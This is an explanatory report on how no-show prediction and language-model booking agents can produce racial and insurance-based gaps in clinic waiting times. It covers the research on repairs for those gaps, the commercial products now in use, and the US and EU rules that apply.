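In this invented example, a doctor has four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00, and five patients each need a slot. Each visit takes exactly 30 minutes, and everyone who comes is on time. The model gives patients A and B each a 90% chance of coming, and patients C, D and E each a 60% chance. The optimiser double-books D and E at 9:00 and puts C in the next slot.

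| Slot | Patient | Chance of coming | Expected wait for a patient who comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | D | 60% | 9.0 minutes |
| 9:00 | E | 60% | 9.0 minutes |
| 9:30 | C | 60% | 10.8 minutes |
| 10:00 | A | 90% | 6.5 minutes |
| 10:30 | B | 90% | 5.8 minutes |

When D comes, there is a 60% chance that E comes too. One of them, equally likely to be either, then waits 30 minutes, so D's expected wait is 0.6 × 0.5 × 30 = 9 minutes. C waits 30 minutes if both D and E come, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 30 = 10.8 minutes. A waits only if C, D and E all come (0.216 × 30 = 6.5), and B only if all four others come (0.194 × 30 = 5.8).

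The total expected waiting time for the session is 28.4 minutes, counting only the waits of patients who come. If the clinic double-booked A and B instead and saw the other three afterwards, the total would be 52.9 minutes, because A and B would both come 81% of the time. The doctor's expected idle time and overtime would be the same in both schedules, since the session overruns only if all five patients come. This is why the optimiser double-books the likely absentees.

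Suppose that C, D and E are Black and that A and B are not. Among patients who come, Black patients wait 9.6 minutes on average, 56% longer than the 6.2 minutes the others wait, even though neither the model nor the optimiser used race. The gap should be smaller in a real clinic, where many Black patients rarely miss an appointment and some other patients often do.

### Thirty per cent longer in the waiting room

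Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely to miss appointments than other patients. The data covered about 40,000 appointments at an outpatient clinic on the East Coast, according to Jercich's news report *Study*. About 60% of the clinic's patients were White and 30% were Black, according to Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc* (2023). With state-of-the-art scheduling methods, Black patients in the data waited about 30% longer than other patients.

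KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) says that a scheduling algorithm led to 33% longer waits for Black patients because it used employment status, ZIP code, insurance type and past no-show rates. A healthcare technology expert gave the same figure and predictors in a radio interview, WLRN's *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions*. Neither names the study, though the description fits the one by Samorani and colleagues. The 33% could be a more exact result for one version of their test, but their own summary says about 30%, which is the safer number to quote.

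The 30% refers to time spent in the waiting room, not to the days or weeks before an appointment, although KFF introduces it under "longer waiting times for appointments". It is a relative increase, so it would add 3 minutes to a 10-minute wait and 18 minutes to an hour-long one.

Healthcare Brew reports that the clinic used the algorithm. In their abstract, Samorani and colleagues say only that the clinic's situation motivated the study and that they tested their methods on simulated and real data. The figure is therefore best understood as an estimate of how long the clinic's patients would wait under this kind of software, not a record of their actual waits.

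### Four repairs and their cost

Shanklin and colleagues compare four ways to reduce the gap, using the results of the 2021 study. Two change the predictions and two change the optimiser's objective. The last column of the table shows the loss in schedule quality compared with ordinary predictive overbooking.

| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictive overbooking | About 30% | None |
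| Give every patient the same predicted chance of coming | None | 14% |
| Leave socioeconomic details out of the predictions | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

Leaving out ZIP code, marital status and employment removes about two-thirds of the gap. The rest remains because the model still uses each patient's history of missed appointments, which also correlates with race. The most effective method, which the researchers call race-aware, keeps the full predictions but has the optimiser try to shorten the wait of whichever racial group would wait longest on average, instead of everyone's wait.

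In the invented session, this means swapping A and C, so A comes at 9:30 and C at 10:00. The average wait falls from 9.6 to 9.2 minutes for Black patients and rises from 6.2 to 8.3 for the others, which cuts the gap from 56% to 11%. The total expected waiting time rises by 3.2 minutes, while the doctor's idle time and overtime stay the same. If the clinic counts one minute of the doctor's time as ten minutes of a patient's, the weighted total of waiting, idle time and overtime rises by about 1%. That is close to the real result, though the match depends on the invented weights.

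In the example, the clinic loses almost nothing from the repair, but patient A, who reliably comes, now expects to wait 10.8 minutes instead of 6.5. Harris called the repair "a rare win-win-win situation" in response to the worry that it penalises such patients, in a press release from the publisher, INFORMS, *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021). Santa Clara Magazine's *Unhealthy AI* says more directly that White patients would have to share in the wait.

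Not everyone in the protected group gains, either. D and E still share a slot and wait as long as before, and the group's average improves only because C waits about a minute less. A clinic that looked only at the average would miss this. The method that protects individuals instead of groups is meant to help patients like D and E, and it doesn't require data on race, but in the study it left a gap of 8% and cost more.

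Shanklin and colleagues also suggest reserving desirable slots. If 30% of patients are Black, for example, the optimiser could consider only schedules that give Black patients at least 20% of those slots. A version that doesn't use race would reserve a share for the third of patients with the highest no-show risk. They give no results for either version.

It is less clear how well the race-aware method works in daily use. Santa Clara Magazine, from Samorani's university, says healthcare facilities got in touch to replace their old algorithm with the new one, but it doesn't name them or give waiting times. In a VCU interview with the same title as the paper, *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Harris says clinics could use the same approach to correct a gap between the sexes, and expects some patients to question the change. A clinic would also need reliable records of patients' race and permission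 to use them for scheduling, which is partly a legal question.

### When absences lead to more absences

A history of missed appointments is often the most useful predictor of a no-show, but it can reflect a patient's income, even though it describes what the patient did and not who the patient is. Santa Clara Magazine gives the example of an hourly worker who skips a check-up because losing two hours' pay would leave too little for the month's rent. The clinic notes the absence and double-books the worker's next appointment. This time the worker comes, waits an extra hour for the doctor and loses three hours' pay.

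An earlier version of the 2021 study, Samorani's *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, suggests that long waits may weaken patients' engagement and so increase no-shows. Each new absence would further lower the patient's predicted chance of coming and would seem to confirm the software's earlier prediction.

This loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* uses appointment data for 42,795 patients of the imaging department at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto. Both no-shows and waits of more than an hour varied with income and the number of caregivers, but that doesn't show that the waits caused the absences. A stronger test would follow patients with the same attendance record, some of whom happened to get a double-booked slot, and compare how many in each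 group came to their next appointment.

### A commercial predictor, and another use for it

Some commercial record systems also include no-show predictors. UCSF Health considered using one from Epic, its electronic health records supplier. HealthLeaders reports that the inputs included ethnicity, religion, body mass index and "financial class", the usual term in hospital records for the type of payer. The software used this information directly rather than through a proxy such as ZIP code.

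UCSF's team built its own version from the patient's past no-shows and features of the appointment, such as the time of day and how far ahead the patient had booked. Sara Murray, a physician who helped lead the work, said it performed about as well as Epic's. Samorani and colleagues did find a 4% loss when they left out socioeconomic details, but they compared the cost of whole schedules rather than the accuracy of predictions, and their clinic had different patients. Murray added that Epic has since improved its model, so the list of its inputs may be out of date.

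The UCSF team was unwilling to use its model for overbooking, even without the personal details. *Study*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises the team's reasoning. Someone may have missed earlier visits because of work, and a patient with obesity who has trouble getting around may arrive on time and find the slot double-booked.

UCSF instead used the predictions to decide whom to help with reminders, phone calls or a ride to the clinic. No-show rates in 12 departments fell by an average of 9% compared with the year before. If that is a relative reduction, a department with a 20% no-show rate would now have a rate of about 18%. The comparison has no control group, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the fall. Still, a wrong prediction does little harm under this policy, because a patient who was going to come anyway just gets an unnecessary phone call, whereas overbooking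 makes that patient wait.

Researchers at MetroHealth in Cleveland have taken a similar approach. Melchionna reports in *AI Can Help Improve Clinical Attendance Among Minority Patients* that their predictions helped staff choose patients for support. The same score can thus improve or worsen access for the same people, depending on how the clinic uses it.

### From a no-show score to a language-model agent

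The main lesson for language-model agents is that a cost target can produce a racial gap even if nobody intends to favor one race and no part of the software is designed to. Suppose a clinic tells a booking agent to keep the doctor's day full and lets it read patients' records. To follow that instruction, the agent might double-book a patient whose file mentions two missed visits. It may also treat "on Medicaid" or "staying in a shelter" as a sign that the patient won't come. In many clinics, the agent might only offer the times that an existing scheduling program makes available. Any gap produced by that program would then affect patients even if the agent treated them all equally.

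In the triage experiments, several language models sent poorer patients to more urgent care, whereas scheduling by predicted no-show tends to give them worse slots. An agent that did both tasks could rate an uninsured woman as more urgent than an insured one and then put her in a double-booked slot because it predicted that she would not come.

The size of the gap doesn't carry over to language models, because the 30% comes from a numerical predictor and a separate optimiser run on one clinic's data. The predictor turns a fixed list of inputs into a probability, so researchers can remove an input, rewrite the optimiser's objective and rerun thousands of appointments. A language model that reads a file and picks a slot in one step has no separate objective to rewrite. Any remark in the notes can affect its choice, which may also differ between runs on the same file. However, a language model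 agent can ask whether the patient needs a ride or a later time.

If the predictor doesn't use race as an input, a counterfactual test that changes only race would miss the gap in waiting times, just as it would miss a gap in transfers that depend on a patient's insurance. To find the gap, a clinic has to compare how long patients in different groups actually wait under its schedules.

An experiment on a language model that allocates slots would need to separate the effect of a cue such as insurance from that of the attendance record. A tester could give the model a half-full calendar and two patients with equally urgent complaints, one of whom must share a slot. If their attendance records are identical, changing one patient's insurance should not affect who shares. A second run could serve as a positive control by giving one patient three missed visits. Repeating both runs with and without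 an instruction to minimise the doctor's idle time would show how much of any gap comes from the clinic's target.

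## Booking and intake agents now in use

Several companies now sell language-model agents that book medical appointments. Some answer the phone for clinics, and others are chatbots that patients ask to find a doctor. Both kinds may have access to a patient's insurance details and address before offering an appointment, and some also have access to the patient's record of attending appointments.

### Agents that answer the clinic's phone

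Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Amazon Connect Health. Kayser (2026) reports in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* that AWS extended the product in November 2026 to manage whole incoming calls. A patient can now book a visit, request a refill and ask about parking in one conversation. According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Health*, the agent can schedule, move or cancel visits, check insurance and look up free slots in the clinic's electronic records. The clinic chooses which of these tasks the agent handles, and whether the agent books visits directly or passes the patient's preferences to staff.

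The results AWS quotes are mostly about identity checks. AWS told Kayser that at UC San Diego Health the agent shortened an average four-minute call by about a minute, freed roughly 630 staff hours a week and cut the number of callers who hang up by 30%. At one minute per call, 630 hours is about 37,800 calls a week. Temple Health in Philadelphia has used the agent since June to verify patients on thousands of calls a week and plans to add refills, password resets and general questions. Neither set of figures includes the number of appointments the agent booked.

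ReferralMD (2026), which makes referral management software, launched a phone agent in August. The agent makes and answers calls, detects the patient's language and books appointments directly in the clinic's calendar. Astrana Health, a Californian healthcare company, uses agents from Third Way Health at several of its medical groups. According to TechTarget's *AI fills front office staffing gaps, but who manages the AI?*, a person takes over when a request becomes too complex or the patient asks for one. An Astrana executive reports about 40% more visits per provider per day, but this is weak evidence for the agents' effect because Astrana also improved its internal processes and owns part of Third Way.

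Some booking agents also give health guidance. The assistant at One Medical, Amazon's primary care company, bases its guidance on the patient's medical history and can reserve a visit for the same or the next day (PYMNTS's *Amazon Adds AI Assistant to One Medical App* (2026)). Such an assistant has to assess how soon a patient needs care, which is what most of the vignette experiments tested.

### Agents that work for the patient

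Zocdoc is an online marketplace where patients look for doctors by specialty and insurance plan. In August 2026, it let users of Google's Gemini app book appointments with its network of more than 200,000 providers (Zocdoc, 2026). In October, it invited other companies' agents to book appointments too. The agents must register, and must get the patient's consent before they book or cancel, according to *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026).

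Pennic (2026), in *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse*, reports that Meta's assistant Muse can now book appointments through Zocdoc, check a patient's coverage and, with some insurers, check how much of the deductible remains. The deductible is what a patient must pay each year before the insurer starts to pay.

Zocdoc claims that bookings by AI agents have doubled about every 12 days since early September. At that rate, they would grow more than a hundredfold in three months, but Pennic gives no number of bookings, so the total could still be small. Zocdoc makes its existing providers available to these agents automatically, so a clinic can receive patients from an agent it didn't choose. In *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, Bruce (2026) reports that Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer thinks health systems must either block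 patients' agents or build their own.

### One call, step by step

In this invented example, a 52-year-old woman phones an orthopedic clinic about a painful knee. She has Medicaid and no car, and she missed two visits last year. Her calf has also been swollen since a long bus journey, a possible sign of a blood clot, but she doesn't think to mention it at first. The steps follow AWS's descriptions, except for the symptom questions, which would come from the clinic's own triage rules or a separate intake agent.

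| Step | Cue available | Decision it could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | ZIP code, phone number | Whether the agent continues or sends her to staff |
| Reason for visit | Her language, her wording, any remark about money | Whether the call counts as a routine booking or a medical concern |
| Insurance check | Medicaid, and whether the insurer has approved the visit | Which doctors she can see, and whether the booking goes ahead |
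| Symptom questions | Notes on housing, work or earlier diagnoses | Which questions the agent asks, and how urgent it thinks she is |
| Matching to a visit type | Insurance, reason for visit | A long first visit, a short one or an urgent one |
| Offer of slots | Missed visits, no car | Which day and location, and whether she shares a slot |
| Booking or handover | Everything above, plus signs of frustration | An appointment now, or a wait for a member of staff |

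AWS's *Agent customization* describes an identity check that requires a phone or medical record number, a date of birth, and either a ZIP code or the last four digits of a Social Security number. A clinic that asks for the ZIP code therefore introduces an implied cue into the call before the patient has described a symptom. In the headache experiment, a ZIP code was enough to change Gemini's emergency referrals. The risk is smaller if the software sends the model only the result of the check, not the patient's answers. The check can also exclude people directly, because someone who has moved between shelters may no longer know which ZIP code the clinic has on file.

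AWS's *Announcing agentic AI for healthcare patient engagement in Amazon Connect (Preview)* describes an agent that finds a doctor and confirms the patient's coverage before it asks which day suits her. Checking coverage first can keep her from being booked with a doctor who doesn't accept Medicaid, but it can also end the booking. Healthcare Dive reports an example from Naji Shafi, who runs AWS's healthcare AI business, in which a clinic lets the agent schedule an expensive service only after the patient's insurer has approved it.

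AWS says that its phone agents give no clinical advice and transfer medical concerns to staff. To do this, an agent must recognise a medical concern, which is itself a triage decision. If the woman says that her knee hurts and her leg is "a bit puffy", the agent must either offer her a routine slot or transfer her to a nurse. Her insurance or housing could affect this choice, as they affected the models' recommendations in the vignette experiments, although the agent has only two options.

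Community Health Network, which runs urgent care centres in Walgreens pharmacies, requires patients booking online to tick a box confirming that their symptoms are not an emergency. Patients who miss the box get stuck, and an agent shows them how to go back and tick it, according to TechTarget's *Are AI agents the key to optimizing online appointment scheduling?*. The rule is the same for every patient, but it relies on patients knowing which symptoms are dangerous. Someone who left the box empty because she was unsure needs different help from someone who overlooked it.

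A patient's attendance record may matter more than their symptoms when a booking agent offers slots. *Patient Scheduling and Outreach*, from the company Amigo, describes an agent that looks up earlier no-shows, transport problems and the care team's notes on urgency during the call. The agent could use this information to offer the woman with the sore knee a nearer clinic or a ride. It could also double-book her slot, as happened to patients likely to miss appointments in the no-show simulations.

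Being transferred to staff can be better or worse for a patient than booking through the agent. AWS's agent transfers callers who are frustrated, ask for a person or have trouble communicating, and it gives staff a summary so that patients needn't repeat themselves. On a weekday morning, the woman may reach someone who hears about her calf and acts on it. At two in the morning, she may have to wait for a call back, while other callers book at once. The summary can also pass cues to the receptionist, who may read that she has Medicaid and missed two visits before speaking to her.

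### A rule, a target or the model

Suppose 500 Medicaid patients and 500 privately insured patients call the same clinic with similar complaints. The booking agent offers a visit within a week to 300 of the privately insured callers, but to fewer of the Medicaid callers. The clinic's rules or a target such as filled slots or revenue could cause this gap. If neither does, the model may be responding to the word "Medicaid".

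ReferralMD lists insurance requirements among the scheduling rules its customers can define, along with visit reason, location and specialty. A clinic could use such a rule to avoid booking Medicaid patients with a doctor who has no contract with the programme, or to limit new Medicaid patients to Thursday afternoons. The logs would show the scheduling software returning a shorter list of slots whenever the payer is Medicaid, whatever the patient says. Because the clinic wrote the rule, it is responsible for it and can change it.

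Automation can make an existing rule stricter. A receptionist may make an exception and find a Monday slot for a Medicaid patient who is in a lot of pain. ReferralMD promises that its agent schedules "exactly as staff would", but it means that the agent follows the written rules, which staff sometimes bend. Third Way's chief executive told TechTarget that exceptions to payment policy need a person. If a clinic automates the rule and keeps no one available to make exceptions, it has changed its policy, perhaps without noticing.

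The way a company charges can give its agents a target. Sierra, which sells agents to health systems and insurers, bills its customers only when an agent gets a result such as a booked appointment. One of its founders said that an agent had doubled mammogram bookings, but Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) notes that he didn't say how many people had the scan. Clinics also have a financial reason to want bookings. Zocdoc's *6 Lessons Learned from Early Adopters of AI Agents* estimates that each missed call loses $200 to $300 in revenue.

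In *Will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?* (2026), Zocdoc's founder, Kharraz, describes the incentives as aligned. Providers pay Zocdoc a fee when it helps them book new patients, and some companies whose agents use the service can earn revenue too. This works well for a patient whose insurance many doctors accept. Booking takes more work for a patient who needs an interpreter, a referral letter and one of the few doctors who take her plan, and it is more likely to fail. A flat fee per booking can therefore favor patients who are easy to place, even though the fee doesn't depend on insurance.

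A per-booking fee affects what an agent recommends only indirectly, if the clinic writes "keep the schedule full" into the agent's standing instructions or the vendor tries several versions of the agent and keeps the one that books the most patients. Anyone who reads the instructions can see the clinic's target, but when the vendor has selected a version this way, every log may look ordinary, and only a comparison between versions would show that the newer one books fewer Medicaid patients. The clinic is responsible for a target it sets and the vendor for what it optimises, though a clinic that pays per booking has encouraged the vendor's choice.

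An unrequested shift is harder to find, partly because each call sounds reasonable on its own. In such a case, the model offers the Medicaid patient a later date or hands her over more often, even though the scheduling software returns the same slots for both patients and no instruction mentions insurance or revenue. If 270 of the 500 Medicaid callers got a visit within a week, compared with 300 of the others, a gap that large would occur by chance in about one of 18 comparisons. Real callers also differ in other ways, so showing that the model caused the gap requires rerunning the same call with only the insurance changed.

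Logs can distinguish a scheduling rule from a shift in the model's recommendations only if they include every slot the software returned, as well as the one the patient took. AWS describes monitoring and tracing tools for agents that make scheduling calls. Its phone agent reads the health record during the call but does not store patient data, so the clinic may also need to know what the record contained that day to reconstruct a decision.

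The vendor can best correct an unrequested shift in the model's recommendations, because it chooses the model and can test it before a sale. But the clinic may bear more of the formal responsibility for the shift, even though it neither trained nor selected the model. TechInformed reports that AWS's user guide says Amazon Connect Health is not a medical device and that healthcare providers are fully responsible for coordinating patients' care.

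When a patient uses her own agent, the clinic may have no relevant log. If Muse finds that she still has $3,000 of her deductible to pay and suggests that she wait a month, the orthopedic clinic never receives a request, and its records don't show that she put off a visit because of her deductible. Waiting might be reasonable for a stable old injury, but not for a swollen calf.

### From a written case to a live call

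Unlike a model answering a vignette, an agent can ask questions before it recommends anything. Once the woman has said that her calf swelled suddenly, her case is less ambiguous, so a cue should affect the recommendation less. But the model also chooses the questions. If it asks Medicaid patients more about transport and less about symptoms, it will have less information about their illness when it picks a slot. Most vignette experiments can't detect this, because every version of the case contains the same clinical facts.

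A phone call also contains cues that a written case lacks, such as an accent. In some systems, separate software turns speech into text, so an accent reaches the model only through transcription errors. Other models process the sound directly and could respond to the voice. Transcription errors can affect callers as much as the associations a model makes with an accent. A caller whom the software keeps mishearing may become frustrated, and the agent then sends her to the staff queue.

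Language can have a similar effect. When appointment booking was still in preview, AWS's *Amazon Connect Health FAQs* listed English as the only language the phone agents supported. At a clinic that used such an agent, a Spanish speaker would have needed a person to book an appointment, while English speakers could book at any hour. An agent that detects the caller's language, like ReferralMD's, removes that barrier, but its advice may vary with the language of the question, as Gemini's did in Wong's experiment.

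Tool calls, the requests that a model sends to other software, can limit the effect of a patient's insurance, income, race or housing. The agent can offer only the slots that the calendar returns. For specialty visits, AWS's agent follows the health system's triage rules. If a rule sends every caller with a swollen calf to a nurse, insurance cannot change that outcome, provided the software recognises the swelling from what the patient says. It may not recognise it from "a bit puffy".

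The same tool calls can bring more cues into the conversation. An agent that reads the record may find years of notes that mention homelessness, missed visits and unpaid bills together. Experiments that add a single line about the patient cannot measure the combined effect of these cues.

Any shift in an agent's recommendations is likely to do more harm when humans review less of its work. According to Healthcare Dive, a clinician must approve the notes and billing codes that Amazon Connect Health produces. The clinic can let the agent complete bookings without approval. Third Way's staff confirm that appointments went through, review calls that went badly and investigate interactions that their quality-control software flags. These checks can catch a failed booking or an angry caller, but they are less likely to catch a polite call in which a Medicaid patient accepts an appointment in three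 weeks when the agent would have offered a privately insured patient next Tuesday.

AWS also has a second language model judge the output of the first. Shafi told Healthcare Dive that its verdicts correlate highly with people's. Such a judge can find unsafe answers, but like a human reviewer, it can miss unfair treatment if it reviews one call at a time. If one patient with a sore knee is offered a Tuesday slot and another a later one, both offers may be acceptable, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares them.

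When one model handles many calls, even a small shift in its decisions affects a lot of people. Suppose a health system with 37,800 calls a week, the number implied by UC San Diego's savings, uses an agent for booking. AWS estimates that half of patients' calls are about appointments. If 10% of those calls contained a particular cue, and the cue changed the result 2% of the time, it would affect about 38 patients a week, or 2,000 a year. The 10% and the 2% are invented. Receptionists might be just as biased on average, but their biases would vary, so a patient who called again would be more likely to get a different answer than with a single model.

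An agent can also keep a uniform record of thousands of comparable calls, which few reception desks have ever done. These records can help patients only if someone checks them for differences between groups.

An agent that only books visits, with fixed visit types and reliable rules for danger signs, has less influence over how urgent a patient's case is rated than the models in the vignette experiments had. Its largest effects probably come from the clinic's insurance rules and from decisions about which patients to hand over to staff. The vignette results apply more directly to One Medical's assistant and to general chatbots such as Gemini and Muse when patients first ask them whether to see a doctor and then ask them to book a visit.

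### What vendors' figures leave out

All the performance figures above come from the companies that sell the agents or from their customers, not from independent audits. They cover call times, hang-ups, bookings and visits, and none are broken down by insurance, race, accent or language. AWS lists five evaluation steps: automated performance tests, reviews by clinical specialists, checks against source documents, filters for harmful content and output format checks. The list does not include a comparison between groups of patients.

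An overall improvement can hide a loss for some patients. Suppose 10% of callers in every group hang up before a clinic installs an agent, and 7% of all callers hang up afterwards, the same 30% fall that AWS reports for UC San Diego. If four in five callers speak fluent English and their rate falls to 5.5%, the rate for everyone else must have risen to 13%. These numbers are invented, but UC San Diego's published total would be the same whether or not some patients fared worse.

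Counting bookings has a similar limitation. For the mammogram campaign, Health Data Management suggests tracking how many people were on the original list, how many the agent reached, how many accepted a slot and how many had the scan. Counting Medicaid and privately insured patients separately at each stage would show where the groups began to differ. If the agent reached both groups equally but fewer Medicaid patients accepted a slot, the first thing to check would be the times or locations it offered. If both groups accepted equally but fewer Medicaid patients arrived, the cause might be transport, or an insurance problem that the agent missed when it booked.

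## Which uses of insurance and identity the rules allow

A clinic needs a patient's insurance details to determine her eligibility, that is, whether her plan covers a particular doctor or service and what she will owe. Medical priority, or how soon she needs care compared with other patients, is separate. A booking agent that looks for an orthopedist who accepts Medicaid is checking eligibility. If it offers a Medicaid patient a later date than a privately insured patient with the same symptoms and the same choice of doctors, it is using insurance to set priority.

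Most eligibility checks help the patient. The agent can check her plan, tell her what the visit will cost, and tell her whether the clinic has a discount for people on low incomes. She can verify these facts and object if the record is wrong.

The two uses overlap when the only surgeon in her network has no opening for two months. Her insurance then delays her care, although the agent hasn't ranked her below anyone. The agent can still help by explaining the delay and giving the price of an earlier visit elsewhere. But a caller with chest pain who hears even an accurate price for an emergency visit may decide to stay at home, so an agent should ask about danger signs before it mentions money.

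### Should the payer affect a routine wait?

Medicaid usually pays doctors less than private insurers do, and most American doctors are allowed to refuse it. The main argument for letting a patient's insurance affect waiting times is that a clinic that can limit its Medicaid appointments might take some Medicaid patients instead of none. Many countries with public health systems also let people pay privately for a faster appointment. A few extra weeks rarely harm someone who needs a routine skin check.

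The financial argument better supports limiting the number of Medicaid patients than scheduling them later. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic has 100 slots a week and fixed costs of $10,000, and that private insurers pay $150 a visit and Medicaid pays $80. If every slot is filled, the clinic covers its costs with up to 71 Medicaid visits. If 40 of the visits are Medicaid visits, it earns $12,200 whether those patients come on Monday or on Friday. Scheduling them last brings in more money only if privately insured patients would otherwise go elsewhere. That may well be true, but a clinic should have evidence for it before making Medicaid patients wait.

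The argument also depends on "non-urgent" being a reliable label. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, ChatGPT Health rated about half of emergencies as less urgent than they were. If a clinic sends everyone with a routine label and no insurance to a slower queue, the uninsured, who have fewer other places to go, bear more of the harm from such mistakes. An openly stated limit on numbers, with an exception for anyone whose symptoms get worse, is easier to defend than a hidden delay.

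### Five sets of rules

No single law covers all of these decisions. The table lists the rules that matter most for triage and booking agents.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it restrict the use of insurance? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA), US | Hospitals with an emergency department that take Medicare | Yes, in emergency departments | In force |
| Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, US | Health programmes that receive federal money | No | In force, except for provisions on gender identity |
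| Medicaid managed care rules, US | States and the private plans that run Medicaid for them | Indirectly, through standards for members' access | Maximum waits due from July 2027 |
| AB 3030, California | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | No, it requires disclosure of AI | In force since January 2025 |
| AI Act, EU | Developers and users of high-risk systems | No specific ban | Duties for emergency triage due from December 2027 |

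### EMTALA starts at the hospital door

Congress passed EMTALA in 1986 to stop hospitals from turning emergency patients away or transferring them too early, according to the US government's brief in *Roberts v. Virginia*. Under *42 U.S.C.A. sec 1395dd*, when someone "comes to the emergency department" and asks for examination or treatment, the hospital must find out whether they have an emergency condition. It may not delay the examination to ask about payment or insurance.

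Hospital staff can ask about insurance at check-in as long as the question doesn't delay the examination or treatment, according to *You have rights in an emergency room under EMTALA*, a guide from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. An intake agent on a tablet could therefore collect a patient's insurance details while she waits for a nurse, but it could not make her fill in the insurance page before she joins the queue.

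EMTALA sets no maximum wait, so a patient with a sprained wrist may lawfully wait for hours in a crowded department. If triage software moved her down the list because she was uninsured, the law's ban on delay might not apply, since it covers delays made to ask about payment. The hospital could still breach its duty to provide an "appropriate" screening, which courts have mostly interpreted as the same screening for patients with similar symptoms.

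In *Roberts* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a patient suing over a failure to stabilise her condition need not prove that the hospital had an improper motive. The Court left open whether the same is true of the screening duty. The answer could matter in a lawsuit involving software, which has no motive.

EMTALA doesn't govern most of the conversations in which an agent decides where to send someone, because a patient who phones a clinic or types her symptoms into a chatbot at home has not come to an emergency department.

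### Section 1557 and decision tools

Section 1557 applies to many more providers, since it covers any health programme that receives federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) implements it through *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), which counts payments under Medicare Part B, the part that covers doctors' services, as federal money. The regulation's general ban prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age, disability or any combination of these, but does not list income, insurance or housing (eCFR, *Discrimination prohibited*).

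The same rule covers "patient care decision support tools" in 45 CFR 92.210. HHS defines these as any tools, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions, and confirms that the term includes AI. Providers must not discriminate through such tools on the six protected grounds. They also have a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

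HHS wrote these duties with fixed formulas in mind. One of its examples is an equation for kidney function that gave a different result if the doctor selected "Black" as the patient's race, which led to fewer referrals of Black patients to kidney specialists. Doctors don't have to select a race when they use a language model, but almost every medical record states the patient's age and sex, and many state race. A hospital would have trouble arguing that a model that reads the whole record doesn't use these details.

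What counts as reasonable depends on the provider. HHS expects more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice, according to its letter to providers, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). HHS may also consider whether the provider has customised the tool, as a clinic does when it writes its own standing instructions for an agent. It also suggests checking whether a tool's output varies with race, sex or another protected characteristic, which a counterfactual test measures.

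A contract with a vendor does not remove these duties. In the 2024 rule, HHS says that each provider must comply independently and that its liability doesn't depend on the developer's. HHS also refused to exempt providers that use a tool as its developer intended. HHS did not require providers to tell patients which tools they use, so a patient may never learn that a model influenced her care.

### Is scheduling a clinical decision?

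In the preamble explaining the rule, HHS lists patient scheduling among the activities that section 92.210 does not cover, but only "when such activities are unrelated to clinical decision-making affecting patient care".

Whether the provision covers a booking agent depends on whether the agent's task relates to a clinical decision. Moving a yearly check-up from Tuesday to Thursday does not, but deciding whether a caller's "puffy" leg calls for a routine slot or a nurse is a clinical decision, even if the vendor sells the product as scheduling software. An agent that does both would probably be covered for the second task.

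Scheduling that falls outside 92.210 is still subject to the general ban on discrimination, which covers every part of a health programme. A clinic can't justify giving Black patients worse slots by calling the software administrative. HHS also writes that Section 1557 prohibits proxy discrimination, which means using a neutral detail, such as a ZIP code, as a stand-in for race. Providers don't have to search for every tool that uses such indirect measures, but HHS advises caution with tools known to use them.

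In 2024, HHS asked for comments on whether to extend section 92.210 to purely administrative tools. It gave patient scheduling as an example and cited research suggesting that such tools can lead to rushed care for poorer patients. Even if HHS extended the section, it would protect those patients only where the harm was also linked to race, disability or another listed characteristic.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

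The duties to identify and reduce risk took effect on May 1, 2025. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the other provisions, including 92.210, remain in force. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology noted in 2025 that HHS's intentions were unclear after it took down several compliance resources and reorganised.

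A second change weakens protection against unintended racial gaps. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Until July 2026, HHS's Title VI regulation also prohibited methods that "have the effect of" discriminating, as the June text of eCFR's *Discrimination prohibited* shows. A neutral policy has this effect, called disparate impact, when it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS (2026) announced on July 23 that it was ending liability for disparate impact under this regulation. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the department issued the rule with immediate effect and without first asking for public comment.

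Private lawsuits can't fill the gap, because only government agencies have been able to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact rules since the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001 (National Law Review, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, 2026). Section 1557 takes its specific prohibitions on race discrimination from the regulation that HHS has now cut back, so the change probably narrows Section 1557 too. One counterargument is that these specific prohibitions do not limit the Section 1557 rule's general ban on discrimination, as the rule itself provides.

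In the no-show study by Samorani and colleagues, a neutral method made Black patients wait longer. HHS could once have investigated a clinic under Title VI for such a gap. Now it would need evidence that the clinic intended to treat Black patients worse or chose its inputs to stand in for race.

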